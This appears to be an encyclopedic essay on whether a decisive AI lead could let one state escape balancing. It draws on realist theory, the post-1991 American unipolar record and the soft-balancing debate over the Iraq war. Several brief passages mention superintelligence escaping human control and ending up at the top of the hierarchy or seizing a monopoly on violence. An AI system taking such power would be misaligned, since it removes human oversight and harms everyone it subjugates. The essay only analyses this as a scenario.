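# Whether a decisive AI lead would make a dominant state impossible to balance

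## What balancing a dominant state means, and how AI could prevent it

Balancing is what states do to stop a stronger state from dominating them. No world government protects one country from another, a condition scholars of international relations call anarchy, so a state that fears a powerful neighbour has to arrange its own protection. European states repeatedly formed coalitions against Louis XIV's France and later against Napoleon's. In the Second World War, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States allied to defeat Hitler's Germany despite deep mutual distrust. Nuclear weapons have since given a handful of states a further safeguard, because even a much stronger enemy would risk losing its cities if it attacked them.

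Some writers think a large enough lead in artificial intelligence (AI) could make one state impossible to balance. Most of them have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do, or superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all of it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". They also note that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to preserve nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and that others expect espionage to erase any lead before it matters much.

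### Arming, allying and deterring

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the best-known modern version of balance-of-power theory, divides balancing into internal and external efforts. A state balances internally by building up its own economy and armed forces or finding a cleverer strategy. The Soviet Union did so after 1945, when it devoted heavy resources to building an atomic bomb, which it tested in 1949. A state balances externally by strengthening or enlarging its own alliance, or by breaking up an opposing one. Western European governments did so in 1949, when they joined the United States in NATO.

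Waltz thought internal effort more reliable than alliances, since a state controls its own arsenal better than it controls its allies. Parent and Rosato (2015), in *Balancing in Neorealism*, found that over the past two centuries great powers usually avoided balancing through alliances but consistently armed themselves and imitated their rivals' military advances. If they are right, an AI lead that nobody could imitate would take away the method great powers have relied on most and leave them dependent on alliances.

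Deterrence is a third check. Arming and finding allies are ways to even out the balance of strength, but a state can deter an attack without closing the gap if it can make the attacker lose more than it could gain. Nuclear weapons come from a state's own effort too, but it needs far fewer of them to deter an enemy than to match it. It does need a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force.

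Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, who worked on technology and national security at the White House, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a contest between nuclear powers depends less on who has more weapons or money than on who cares more about the outcome and is more willing to risk nuclear war. This protects the weaker side, because a state defending its territory or regime has strong reasons to take that risk, so its opponents can push it only so far.

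### Siding with the strong, hedging and saying no

Weaker states often don't balance. They may bandwagon, siding with the stronger state for protection or a share of the gains, as Mussolini's Italy did when it entered the war on Germany's side in June 1940 as France was collapsing. Or they may hedge, cooperating with a strong state while keeping some insurance against it. Singapore, for example, trades heavily with China but lets American warships use its naval base.

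A government can also refuse a single request without opposing the other state's power in general. In 1986 France would not let American bombers cross its airspace on their way to attack Libya, but it stayed in the Atlantic alliance and was not trying to weaken the United States. Such a refusal can look very much like soft balancing, in which states use diplomacy, institutions, economic measures or refusal of access to make a stronger state's policies harder to carry out. Scholars disagree about how to distinguish the two.

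These distinctions affect what one can infer if few states resist a country with a large AI lead. The others might be unable to resist, or they might be content with its position or benefiting from it. Scholars have debated the same question about the United States after 1991.

### Three meanings of "impossible to balance"

The phrase can carry three claims of very different weight:

- *Matching*: no rival can equal the leader's overall power.
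- *Denial*: no rival can stop the leader from achieving a particular goal, such as taking an island or shutting down another country's AI programme.
- *Survival*: no rival can protect its own existence as an independent state.

Russia shows that a state can protect its survival and deny a stronger rival some of what it wants without matching the rival's overall power. Winter-Levy put the American economy at about 15 times the size of Russia's and called American conventional forces far superior. Russia has no prospect of matching either. It equals the United States only in its stock of nuclear warheads, which is the main reason it can still protect itself and limit what the United States does. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States armed the Ukrainians but kept its own troops out, in large part because it did not want to fight a nuclear power directly.

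The same could be true of a state with a great lead in AI. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an analysis from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that AGI on the battlefield would give a country a significant advantage in war but would not protect it from an adversary's nuclear weapons. Nor would AGI remove several other constraints on turning military strength into political results.

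Whether rivals can deny a leading state what it wants depends on its goal. They might be unable to stop it from sinking a fleet but able to stop it from governing a hostile city, so the claim that nobody can balance it means little without a specific goal. However, rivals that can no longer protect their own survival lose most of their power to deny the leader anything, because a state that exists only by the leader's permission can refuse it very little.

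In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use the term "trampling" for using an overwhelming AI advantage to end another country's existence. They doubt that AI will make trampling possible, but argue that adversaries who feared it strongly enough might go to war to prevent it.

### Decisive strategic advantage

A lead too large to balance is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as a level of "technological and other advantages" sufficient to enable its holder to achieve "complete world domination". The definition does not specify whether the holder would pursue domination or how long the opportunity would last.

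Later writers define "decisive strategic advantage" differently. In the Substack post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale applies the term to a state that can disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses a stricter definition that requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by one's opponents. Under Patell and Guest's definition, the holder can secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. A state could meet pimpale's definition for a month, while its rivals' submarines happened to be traceable, and still fall far short of Patell and Guest's. People who disagree about whether AI could yield such an advantage may therefore be using different definitions.

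*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, distinguishes two levels of advantage that AI-designed weapons might bring. The lower level, "subnuclear dominance", would let a state project power widely and subdue adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. The paper's examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic electromagnetic pulse devices, and next-generation drones.

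The higher level is a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the leader's will. It could come from technologies that remove a rival's ability to retaliate, such as sensors that reveal submarines anywhere in the ocean, AI that locates every mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence that stops any retaliatory strike. A rival facing subnuclear dominance has lost any hope of matching the leader and much of its power of denial, but it can still protect its survival if it has a secure nuclear force. A strategic monopoly would remove that protection too.

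### The argument in six premises

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements by people who expect something like a strategic monopoly and calls their shared view the "dominance doctrine". On this view, AI systems will take over AI research, and the first state to reach this point will gain a lead that nobody can close, because its better systems will also improve faster. It would use them to design and mass-produce new weapons, and at some point it could neutralise its opponents with few resources and little risk.

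Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and the most explicit of those they quote, thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI progress accelerates sharply. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written more hopefully of democracies turning AI superiority into an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal.

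That chain leaves several things unsaid. Written out in full, the argument that AI could make a dominant state impossible to balance has six premises:

1. The leader's advantage in AI lasts or grows. The usual reason is the one just given, that AI speeds up AI research and so widens a small initial gap.
2. Rivals cannot copy their way back, whether by stealing models, training their own systems on the leader's outputs or discovering the same methods for themselves.
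3. The lead becomes military superiority that cheap weapons cannot offset. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, critics of the idea of a race, reconstruct the first half of this step: AGI automates most labour, which speeds up economic growth and invention, and wealth and technology then turn into military power. The second half is there because drones, mines and missiles cost little and have often let weak forces hurt strong ones.
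4. That superiority defeats nuclear deterrence. The leader must be able to destroy its rivals' arsenals, cut their commanders off from them or intercept what they launch. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* makes the case through cost: by the mid-2030s, AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build, which would bring a disarming strike within reach of the state with the lead.
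5. No coalition forms against the leader, or none acts in time. Other states could pool their forces and their AI programmes, or they could threaten to sabotage the leading project before it is finished, which Hendrycks and colleagues think they would.
6. The leader does not need the cooperation of foreigners or of its own citizens. Hendrycks and colleagues supply part of the reasoning when they describe AI agents as "turning capital into labor", so that a state's power comes to rest on its stock of AI chips more than on the size of its population.

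A slow rise in capability would weaken the premises about lasting leads, copying and coalitions. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it brought a very rapid or discontinuous leap. If military capability rose gradually, other states could run their own projects and keep rough parity, or see where the leading project was heading and interfere with it.

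The whole argument also depends on the assumption that the leading state controls its own AI. Amadori and colleagues treat this belief as central to the dominance doctrine, and it separates the doctrine's adherents from people who expect superintelligence to escape human control. If it did escape, the AI itself might end up at the top of the hierarchy, as Rendall and colleagues point out.

### Which conclusions need which premises

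The strongest conclusion is that the leader could end the independence of any other state, including nuclear-armed ones, and keep that power indefinitely. This conclusion requires all six premises. Suppose someone gives each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all six are true is then 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is invented, and the premises tend to be true or false together, since a sudden enough leap in AI would make most of them more likely at once. Even so, someone can think each premise is plausible and still think the conclusion is improbable.

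Weaker conclusions need less.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs | Premises it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| No single rival can match the leader | 1 and 2 | 3, 4, 5 and 6 |
| No group of rivals can match the leader | 1, 2 and 5 | 3, 4 and 6 |
| No rival can deny the leader a particular goal | 3, with 1, 2 and 5 for as long as the effort takes | 4, if no nuclear power would risk war over the goal; 6, if force alone can achieve it |
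| No state without nuclear protection can secure its survival | 1, 2, 3 and 5, with 6 if the leader means to rule and not just destroy | 4 |
| No state at all can secure its survival, ever | All six | None |

The fourth row roughly describes what subnuclear dominance would mean in practice, and it would still be a serious outcome. Nine states have nuclear weapons and more than 180 do not. Non-nuclear states without a nuclear-armed ally would have only conventional forces and other countries' goodwill to rely on. So even if deterrence between the great powers survives any advance in AI, most governments would still have reason to care about the other five premises.

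Another argument for the strongest conclusion relies less on the first two premises. Amadori and colleagues describe how a state with a decisive advantage could use it to stop every other AI programme, by threat or by force. A lead of a few months could be enough, because the leader would have removed the competitors who might have caught up. But it would have to defeat every rival deterrent within those months, probably with weapons that nobody had used in war, and its government would have to be willing to give the order.

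## Why no rival armed to match the United States after 1991

No state has yet held the kind of lead that the six premises describe, but the United States after 1991 came closest. For most of the next two decades no other country made a serious effort to match it, although Waltz's theory implies that one should have. If rivals held back because the American lead was too large to challenge, a larger lead in AI should discourage them even more. If they held back because they felt safe, an AI leader that frightened them could not count on the same restraint.

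### The size of the lead

The American lead was greatest in military power. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) noted in *American Primacy in Perspective* that the United States was about to spend more on defence in 2003 than the next 15 to 20 countries combined, while spending only 3.5 per cent of its GDP. Monteiro, in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), put the American share of world military spending over the previous decade at almost half. He also cites a count in which the American fleet was larger than the other seventeen ocean-going fleets combined, whereas Victorian Britain had wanted a navy as strong as the next two together.

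The United States' economic lead was smaller than its military lead. It produced about 30 per cent of world output in 2000 at market exchange rates, by World Bank figures. Japan produced nearly 18 per cent in 1995, when a strong yen inflated the figure, and its economy was then about 70 per cent as large as the American one. Japan, at least, could have afforded to compete, but it chose to keep defence spending near 1 per cent of GDP.

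The military gap has since narrowed. *World Military Expenditure 2025* (SIPRI 2026) puts American spending in 2025 at $954 billion, or 33 per cent of the world total, and estimates China's at $336 billion, or 12 per cent. American spending now exceeds that of only the next six countries combined. Dollar figures also overstate the American lead, because soldiers and shipyards cost less in China.

The United States now produces about 26 per cent of world output, roughly the same share as in 1991. China's share rose from under 4 per cent in 2000 to about 17 per cent, and its economy is already larger than the American one when adjusted for price differences.

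China paid for its build-up mostly out of economic growth. According to a 2016 article by Brooks and Wohlforth, it spent 2.1 per cent of GDP on defence in 2014, while the United States spent 3.5 per cent. The Soviet Union had spent well over a tenth of its output on arms. China has armed far more than any other rival of the United States, but it has never made an all-out effort like the Soviet Union's.

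### Balancing that came late

Waltz and Christopher Layne, a fellow balance-of-power realist, predicted in the early 1990s that new great powers would soon rise against the United States. In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Layne wrote that these predictions were obviously wrong, but he still thought the reasoning behind them was right.

On that reasoning, other states cannot know how a much stronger state will use its power in future, so even a well-behaved one gives them reason to want protection against it. The reasoning also assumes that countries with great-power economies eventually build great-power militaries. Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), added that dominant powers tend to weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad.

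Waltz attributed the delay to how the Cold War ended. Earlier great wars had left several great powers able to form a new balance, but the Cold War had not. Layne added that Russia, China, Germany and Japan all had internal problems, and that the second-rank powers had reasons both to side with the United States and to oppose it. He also thought realists had underestimated how much harder it is to balance a state that is already dominant than one that is still rising.

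China's rise is the best evidence for this account. Waltz wrote in 2000 that China would become a great power without trying very hard, provided it stayed united and competently governed, and it did. But he also thought Japan was closer to that status than China and expected it to overcome its aversion to nuclear weapons, and Japan still has none. Europe, another of his candidates, has not become a united military power either.

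Waltz predicted that balancing would return but could not say when, so no decade without balancing could prove him wrong. The idea of "economic prebalancing", which Layne applies to China, partly explains the delay. A state that fears provoking the leader by arming too soon may first catch up economically and technologically, and arm later. China's conduct fits this pattern well, but so would that of any poor country that only wanted to become rich.

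### Balancing that cost too much

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that American dominance could be durable and peaceful, contrary to the prevailing view that it would be brief. His reason, as he later put it, was that once one state's share of power passes some threshold, balancing against it becomes "prohibitively costly". He thought the main danger to American dominance was American withdrawal from world affairs.

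His 2002 article with Brooks attributes these costs to the breadth of the American lead. Earlier leading states had been strong in only some respects. Britain in the nineteenth century dominated trade and the seas, but France and Russia both outspent it and had larger forces. The United States led in every dimension at once, so a challenger had no obvious area in which to get ahead.

Geography also worked against any challenger. The United States has oceans on two sides and weak, friendly neighbours on the others, while China, Russia, Japan and Germany all sit close to other large states. Any of them that armed heavily enough to worry Washington would frighten its own neighbours first, and they would arm in response, offsetting its gains.

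A coalition against the United States would have required several governments to coordinate, and the United States could have punished whichever moved first. Some of the obvious members were American allies, which would have had to give up the benefits of the alliance. Brooks and Wohlforth observed that coalitions had several times stopped a state from becoming dominant, but had never brought down a state that was already dominant.

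The behaviour of major powers in the 1990s supported the prediction that no rival would arm to match the United States. Most had cut military spending as a share of GDP since 1995, and the "strategic partnership" between Russia and China had involved no costly commitment by either. The prediction that a challenger's neighbours would react also proved right. As China grew stronger, Japan decided in 2022 to raise its defence spending to 2 per cent of GDP, and Australia arranged to buy nuclear-powered submarines from the United States.

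But China armed despite the American lead. In 2002 Brooks and Wohlforth wrote that no country wanted to face the focused enmity of the United States and that most Chinese weapons were decades old. China now has the largest navy in the world by number of ships, though the American navy is still much larger by tonnage. If the American lead had passed a threshold that ruled out balancing, China's buildup should have stopped near the start.

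In 2016 Brooks and Wohlforth conceded that their earlier approach did not specify how far power had to spread before the world stopped being unipolar. They now put more weight on time, arguing that decades of military spending build up a stock of ships, satellites, bases and skills that a rich newcomer cannot quickly buy. Modern weapons are also harder to make and use than those of the 1930s, so turning wealth into military power takes longer. This claim is more defensible than their original one, but it is about how long balancing takes, and on that point they are no longer so far from Waltz.

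### Power that did not seem threatening

Stephen Walt, a Harvard scholar, argued that states balance against threats rather than power alone. How threatening a state looks depends on its total resources, distance, ability to attack and apparent intentions. The United States was strong, but it was far away and did not seek to annex territory, so the large states of Europe and Asia worried more about each other.

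Layne objected that three of Walt's four factors are closely tied to military strength, so it is hard to tell whether past coalitions formed against power or against threat. He also argued that the distinction disappears when one state is far ahead of the rest. A government that misjudges one of several great powers can still find partners against it, but one that misjudges a single dominant power may find none, so it is safer to judge that power by what it could do.

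Still, Walt's account explains why Germany, Japan and China responded differently to the same American superiority, which the other two accounts explain badly. Germany and Japan relied on American protection and spent little on their militaries. China had the most reason to feel threatened. American troops were stationed in Japan and South Korea, and in 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area during a dispute over Taiwan. China did the most to balance American power and spent much more on its military.

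This isn't conclusive, because China also had by far the fastest-growing economy of the three and would have had more to spend anyway. Still, Japan's restraint in 1995 is hard to attribute to a lack of money.

### Nuclear weapons as a reason to relax

Monteiro argues that a state with a secure nuclear arsenal can accept the leader's superiority in everything else, because a war to conquer it would be too destructive for anyone to start.

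In Monteiro's theory, whether other major powers turn their wealth into arms depends on how the leader treats them. If it makes room for their economic growth and does not try to extend its military dominance in their regions, they have little reason to go beyond a nuclear deterrent. If it tries to hold them back, they have to worry about their long-term security, and they will arm. So the leader can stay militarily dominant only by risking that others will overtake it economically. Monteiro still expected frequent wars in such a world, between the leader and weak states that lacked both nuclear weapons and strong allies.

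By 2000, China was already close to having the protection Monteiro describes. Waltz counted five to seven Chinese missiles that could hit almost any American target and a dozen or more that could reach the west coast. He doubted that any president would attack those missiles and risk losing three American cities if some had gone undetected.

American economic policy was also mostly accommodating at the time. The United States supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 and did not impose sweeping controls on chip exports to China until 2022, when the Chinese build-up was already well under way. Monteiro's defenders can point to the American military presence in East Asia, but that presence was long-standing and had not grown much.

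Part of the answer may be that nuclear weapons protect a country's survival but do little for its other goals. China cannot use a nuclear deterrent to take Taiwan or control the waters around it, so a government with those aims would want ships and missiles even if it felt safe at home. Germany and Japan had no nuclear weapons and relied on the American arsenal, so the security of having their own cannot explain their restraint.

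### Whether unipolarity has ended

In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the United States has become less dominant over twenty years but is still safely ahead of China and far ahead of everyone else. They admit that some measures no longer show this lead, but they also cite the continuing scarcity of balancing as evidence for it. Joshua Shifrinson, in a reply published by the Cato Institute, uses their own indicators to argue that unipolarity is "an artifact of the past". Toft (2025), in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, describes a system already moving towards two poles, the United States and China.

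Much of this is a disagreement over definitions. Monteiro calls the world unipolar as long as only one state can sustain military operations far from home without help. Brooks and Wohlforth pointed out that by this definition the world would stay unipolar even if China's economy grew to ten times the size of America's, if Beijing did not build the forces for such operations. John Mearsheimer, another realist, counts any state that could put up a serious fight against the leader as a great power, so by his definition the world was multipolar even in 1991. In 2016 Brooks and Wohlforth proposed a middle category for China, which they said might become a superpower but had not yet done so.

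A critic in *The Long Unipolar Moment* (2023), an exchange in *Foreign Affairs*, objects that China does not need the best technology to influence major events. The critic argues that China now makes so much "good enough" technology that an American technological edge might not decide a war between them. Brooks and Wohlforth are mainly discussing whether China can match American power, while the critic is discussing whether China can keep the United States from getting its way, so they can both be right. China cannot yet do what the United States does around the world, but it could make a war over Taiwan extremely damaging to the United States.

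### What this implies for a larger lead

Even at its height, American power had clear limits. Layne noted in 2006 that the United States had been unable to suppress the insurgency in Iraq or make North Korea and Iran give up their nuclear programmes. American power never put the survival of a nuclear-armed state in doubt.

An AI lead that let one state disable any arsenal on earth would remove the conditions under which other states stayed calm. Being an ocean away from the leader would no longer reassure them, and states whose deterrents might soon stop working would have reason to act quickly. If Walt or Monteiro is right, governments that did little about American power in 2000 would have strong reasons to resist such a lead as soon as they saw it coming. Their limited response in the 1990s is therefore poor evidence that they would submit to it.

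The record is less encouraging for rivals on whether resistance would work. China needed about a quarter of a century to get from under 4 per cent of world output to its present position. Waltz said a new balance would arrive in "the blink of an eye" by historical standards, but a leader able to disarm its rivals within a year or two could act before then.

David Matolcsi, who works at the European AI Office but was giving his personal views, argued in 2026 that AI will probably bring a much firmer unipolarity than that of 2000, something like a worldwide monopoly on violence. Other countries might remain sovereign in most matters, but they could not keep major weapons or build more powerful AI. One state could gain this monopoly by winning a war, a broad coalition could set it up by agreement, or an AI beyond human control could seize it.

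He thinks unipolarity will probably come, because otherwise hostile great powers would have to keep arming with better and better AI forever, without any of them gaining a decisive lead and using it. He contrasts this with 2000, when the United States would have struggled to stop a Chinese AI programme by force, because China had nuclear weapons and Russia might have stepped in. The lead the United States held then has already shrunk a good deal in the 26 years since.

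In the discussion that followed, one reader cited the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who suspects that unipolarity seems natural partly because centralised solutions are easier to imagine. Another objection was that systems of many states have lasted a very long time. Matolcsi replied that the Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 sovereign states in 1648 and that the same territory now holds about seven, nearly all in the European Union and NATO. But the number of states has not fallen everywhere. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today, largely because empires broke up.

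Almost any arrangement is likely to break down given enough time, including the rule of one state, so the instability of rivalry among several states is not enough to support Matolcsi's conclusion. He also needs unipolarity to be much harder to leave than to enter. He expects AI surveillance and enforcement to make it so, which would require the leader to be able to watch and disarm everyone else indefinitely.

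Bertrand Russell made a similar forecast in the mid-twentieth century. He wrote that by 2000, unless something unforeseen happened, humanity would be extinct, population and civilisation would have collapsed, or a single government would have a monopoly on major weapons. None of these happened. Matolcsi thinks the forecast was reasonable and, looking back, puts the chance of nuclear war or an effective world government by 2000 at about 50 per cent. In his view, Russell failed to foresee that military technology would stall. Hydrogen bombs were still the most powerful weapons in 2000, and nobody had built a reliable defence against the missiles that carried them. If AI restarts rapid invention, one of Russell's outcomes may still occur.

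A critic in the same discussion replied that Russell had not relied on new inventions. Russell expected atomic war once the Soviet Union had enough bombs, and he was wrong because the two sides learned to avoid it, partly by agreeing in 1972 to limit missile defences.

The 1950s also provide evidence against Matolcsi's explanation. Military technology advanced extremely fast in the decade after Russell wrote. The hydrogen bomb arrived in 1952, the intercontinental missile in 1957 and the American submarine that could launch nuclear missiles underwater in 1960. The submarine made retaliation much harder to prevent, which made the balance more stable. Rapid invention driven by AI would lead to Matolcsi's monopoly only if it helped those trying to find and destroy nuclear weapons more than those trying to hide them.

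## Soft balancing: resisting a dominant state without arms

No major power armed to match the United States in the 1990s, but in 2002 and 2003 several tried to stop it from invading Iraq. France, Germany and Russia opposed the war at the United Nations, and Turkey refused to let American troops attack from its territory. In 2005 the journal *International Security* published a debate over whether this opposition was a new, unarmed kind of balancing or just a quarrel about one war. The debate is relevant to AI because states that cannot match a leader's forces may still be able to obstruct it.

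### Balancing or bargaining

Robert Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, argued that major powers were already using soft balancing to "delay, frustrate, and undermine" American policies without directly challenging American military superiority. Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, identified four instruments:

- *Denial of territory*: refusing the leader bases, ports, airspace or a route for its troops.
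- *Diplomatic entanglement*: using the rules and procedures of international bodies to slow the leader down or withhold approval.
- *Economic measures*: Pape had in mind trade blocs that leave the leader out, though governments can also withhold goods it needs.
- *Signals of resolve*: cooperating openly against one policy to show that the same states could do more later.

T. V. Paul of McGill University put more weight on coalitions. In *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005), he described limited diplomatic groupings, especially at the UN, that implicitly threaten to become closer alliances if the leader goes too far. He expected them under three conditions. The leader's power must worry other states without seriously threatening their sovereignty, since a serious threat would drive them to arms. The leader must supply things they cannot get elsewhere, such as protection or a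 large market. And it must find retaliation difficult because the resistance is indirect or at least not military.

Much of this behaviour is older than American dominance. In the decade after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, France left NATO's military command and bought gold from the US Treasury to undermine the dollar-based monetary system, and the main European allies refused to help the United States in Vietnam. Nobody mistook these countries for enemies of the United States, because the Soviet Union was a clear example of one.

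Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, proposed a test of motive. A government is balancing if it acts to protect itself from a danger posed by the leader's power and would not act if the leader were weaker. It is bargaining if it only wants a different policy on some issue.

Speeches are poor evidence of motive, since a president facing an election or selling reactors abroad can gain by talking about a "multipolar" world. Brooks and Wohlforth instead looked at whether an action could constrain the United States and what the government gave up to take it.

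### The Security Council and Iraq

In September 2002 President George W. Bush asked the UN to act against Iraq, which he accused of keeping weapons of mass destruction. France and Russia objected to any text that would implicitly let the United States use force. After eight weeks the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1441, which sent inspectors back and threatened "serious consequences" if Iraq did not comply. The United States agreed to return to the Council for further discussion before attacking. The delay did little to hinder the United States, because it was moving troops to the Persian Gulf in the meantime.

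In January 2003 the French president, Jacques Chirac, learned that the United States would go to war whatever the inspectors found. On 24 February the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second Security Council resolution, declaring that Iraq had missed its last chance. France and Germany asked for at least four more months of inspections. On 5 March they and Russia announced that they would not allow a resolution authorising force to pass, and China took the same position the next day. The sponsors could not get the nine votes they needed from the Council's fifteen members and dropped the draft.

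In January and February, opponents of the war also blocked a request in NATO for surveillance planes and anti-missile batteries to defend Turkey, arguing that approving it would make war look inevitable. They soon dropped their objection, because refusing to protect a member would have damaged the alliance.

The invasion began on 20 March, and Saddam Hussein's government fell within three weeks. The opponents' refusal to approve the war hurt Washington mostly afterwards, when many governments would not send peacekeepers without a UN mandate. Paul also counts Resolution 1546 of June 2004, which returned some sovereignty to an Iraqi government, as a partial victory for the opponents. But the United States had announced a June handover the previous November, as an insurgency grew, so they probably deserve little of the credit.

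### Turkey's vote

American planners wanted to send the 4th Infantry Division through Turkey into northern Iraq while other forces advanced from Kuwait, but Turkey refused passage. The two governments had negotiated over compensation for the cost of the war, the autonomy of Iraq's Kurds and where Turkish troops could go inside Iraq.

On 1 March 2003 the Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 in favour of the deal, with 19 abstentions. The motion failed because the rules required a majority of members present, and it was three votes short. Brooks and Wohlforth cite press accounts that some members may not have understood the rule.

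The division's equipment had to be rerouted to Kuwait by sea, and the division reached Iraq after Baghdad had fallen. Two years later an interviewer asked the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, to name the war's greatest mistake. He pointed to the lost northern route, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Defense Chief Reflects on Invasion Regrets*. He argued that much of Saddam's army and intelligence service had escaped into the northern cities and was now feeding the insurgency, as CBS News' *Rumsfeld Rues Turkish Obstruction* also reported.

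Rumsfeld had an interest in blaming Turkey, because his critics blamed him for sending too few troops. Brooks and Wohlforth judged that the refusal had not made the invasion itself less effective. His claim and theirs could both be true, since overthrowing the government was much easier than controlling the country.

Turkey's refusal to let the United States use its territory could not prevent the war because the United States could invade from elsewhere. If Kuwait and the other Gulf states had also refused, a ground invasion on that scale would have been close to impossible. The effect of refusing territory therefore depends on how many other hosts the dominant state can find, and each potential host has a reason to agree if it expects the others to refuse.

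### Why the opponents of the war resisted

Brooks and Wohlforth then asked why each government had acted as it did. In Germany, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder was trailing in the polls in the summer of 2002 and needed to win back left-wing voters. He refused to support the war even with the Security Council's approval, which a leader mainly concerned with subjecting American power to the UN would not have done.

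Fear of the United States played an even smaller part in Turkey's vote. The governing party's leaders supported the deal, but much of the public remembered the 1991 Gulf War as an economic disaster and worried about Kurdish independence. The army and the opposition expected the motion to pass and left the government to take the blame. After it failed, senior generals tried to get the decision reversed.

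Russia had money at stake, including an oil contract worth about $12 billion and about $8 billion that Iraq owed it. President Vladimir Putin joined the opposition only once France and Germany were leading it, and he kept cooperating with Washington on intelligence and arms control.

France is the hardest case, since Chirac openly linked his position to a preference for a multipolar world. But he had also prepared to join the war, which would have helped to legitimise an expansion of American power in the Gulf. France readied an aircraft carrier and discussed sending 15,000 troops if Iraq defied the inspectors.

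He also tried to avoid the fight at the Council. French officials told the Americans that if they did not seek a second resolution, France would voice its disapproval and stand aside. Bush declined because the British prime minister, Tony Blair, needed a vote for domestic reasons.

This is strong evidence that France was not trying to contain the United States in general. Paul gives more weight to French worries about the international order, and to a wider fear that success in Iraq would encourage Washington to attack other countries, such as Iran. Brooks and Wohlforth would still call that bargaining, because France feared that the war would increase terrorism, not that the United States was a danger to France.

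Part of the dispute is therefore about definitions. Paul accepts that the major powers did not fear for their survival, and he counts resistance as soft balancing only when that fear is absent. Brooks and Wohlforth require a direct threat to a state's security, a requirement that almost nothing in 2003 could have met. Their narrower definition is more useful for predicting what happens when a leader grows stronger. If governments were resisting American power itself, a more powerful leader would meet more resistance, but if they were resisting one war, it might meet none until it did something they disliked.

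Lieber and Alexander (2005), in *Waiting for Balancing*, found soft balancing hard to define or measure and could not tell it apart from traditional diplomatic friction. They argued that other states were not balancing against the United States because its strategy threatened only a few regimes and terrorist groups, while most countries shared its aims or had no stake in the conflict.

### Kosovo, Russia's partnerships and European defence

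Kosovo, the other case Paul examined, comes closer to balancing than Iraq does. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop its attacks on Kosovo's Albanians. Russia and China feared a precedent for intervention in their own regions, such as Chechnya and Xinjiang. They threatened to veto any UN Security Council resolution authorising force, so NATO acted without one. When they asked the Council to halt the bombing, they lost by twelve votes to three.

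Russia had more influence on the settlement. It helped persuade the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, to accept NATO's terms, and it obtained a place in the peacekeeping force for about 3,600 of its troops. The ceasefire left Kosovo formally inside Yugoslavia, but Kosovo declared independence in 2008 with American support.

Besides Iraq, Brooks and Wohlforth examined three cases that other writers had treated as soft balancing. The most serious was Russia's partnership with China and India, because Russian arms sales shifted military power towards the buyers. They found that Russia was mainly trying to save its arms industry, which was producing less than a third of its 1992 output. They judged that Moscow would have been just as eager to sell if the United States had cut its defence budget by two-thirds. Russia also sold India better weapons than it sold China, which it distrusted,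 and its 2001 treaty with China included no promise of mutual defence.

Their second case was Russia's nuclear cooperation with Iran, which they also attributed to money. The reactor at Bushehr was worth up to $1 billion to an industry with few customers at home. When evidence of Iran's weapons-related work emerged in 2002 and 2003, Russia pressed Iran to accept stricter inspections and got it to agree to return the reactor's fuel.

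The third was the European Union's plan for a 60,000-strong rapid reaction force. European officials wanted it because they expected the United States to do less in places like the Balkans. They were not willing to pay for forces that could constrain the United States, and total EU defence spending was falling while the rhetoric grew bolder.

Brooks and Wohlforth's findings on Iran and Europe still seem sound for that period, but their account of Russia has held up less well. In 2005 they could point to weak trade between Russia and China and to both countries' dependence on Western capital. Trade between the two has since grown from about $20 billion in 2004 to about $245 billion in 2024, and China has supplied Russia with electronics and machine tools during its war in Ukraine. They still have no mutual defence treaty, but each now treats the United States as its main adversary. Paul had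 allowed that soft balancing could turn into hard balancing. The later alignment doesn't show that he was right about Russia's and China's motives in 2001, however, because Russia's break with the West came mostly over Ukraine.

### The defenders' later answers

Paul replied most fully in *Restraining Great Powers* (2018), a book that traces soft balancing from the Concert of Europe, the nineteenth-century system of consultation among the great powers, to the present. If states used soft balancing long before 1991, it cannot be just a label for complaints about American dominance. But it failed in several of his cases. In the 1930s, the League of Nations used diplomacy and sanctions against Japan, Italy and Germany and did not stop any of them.

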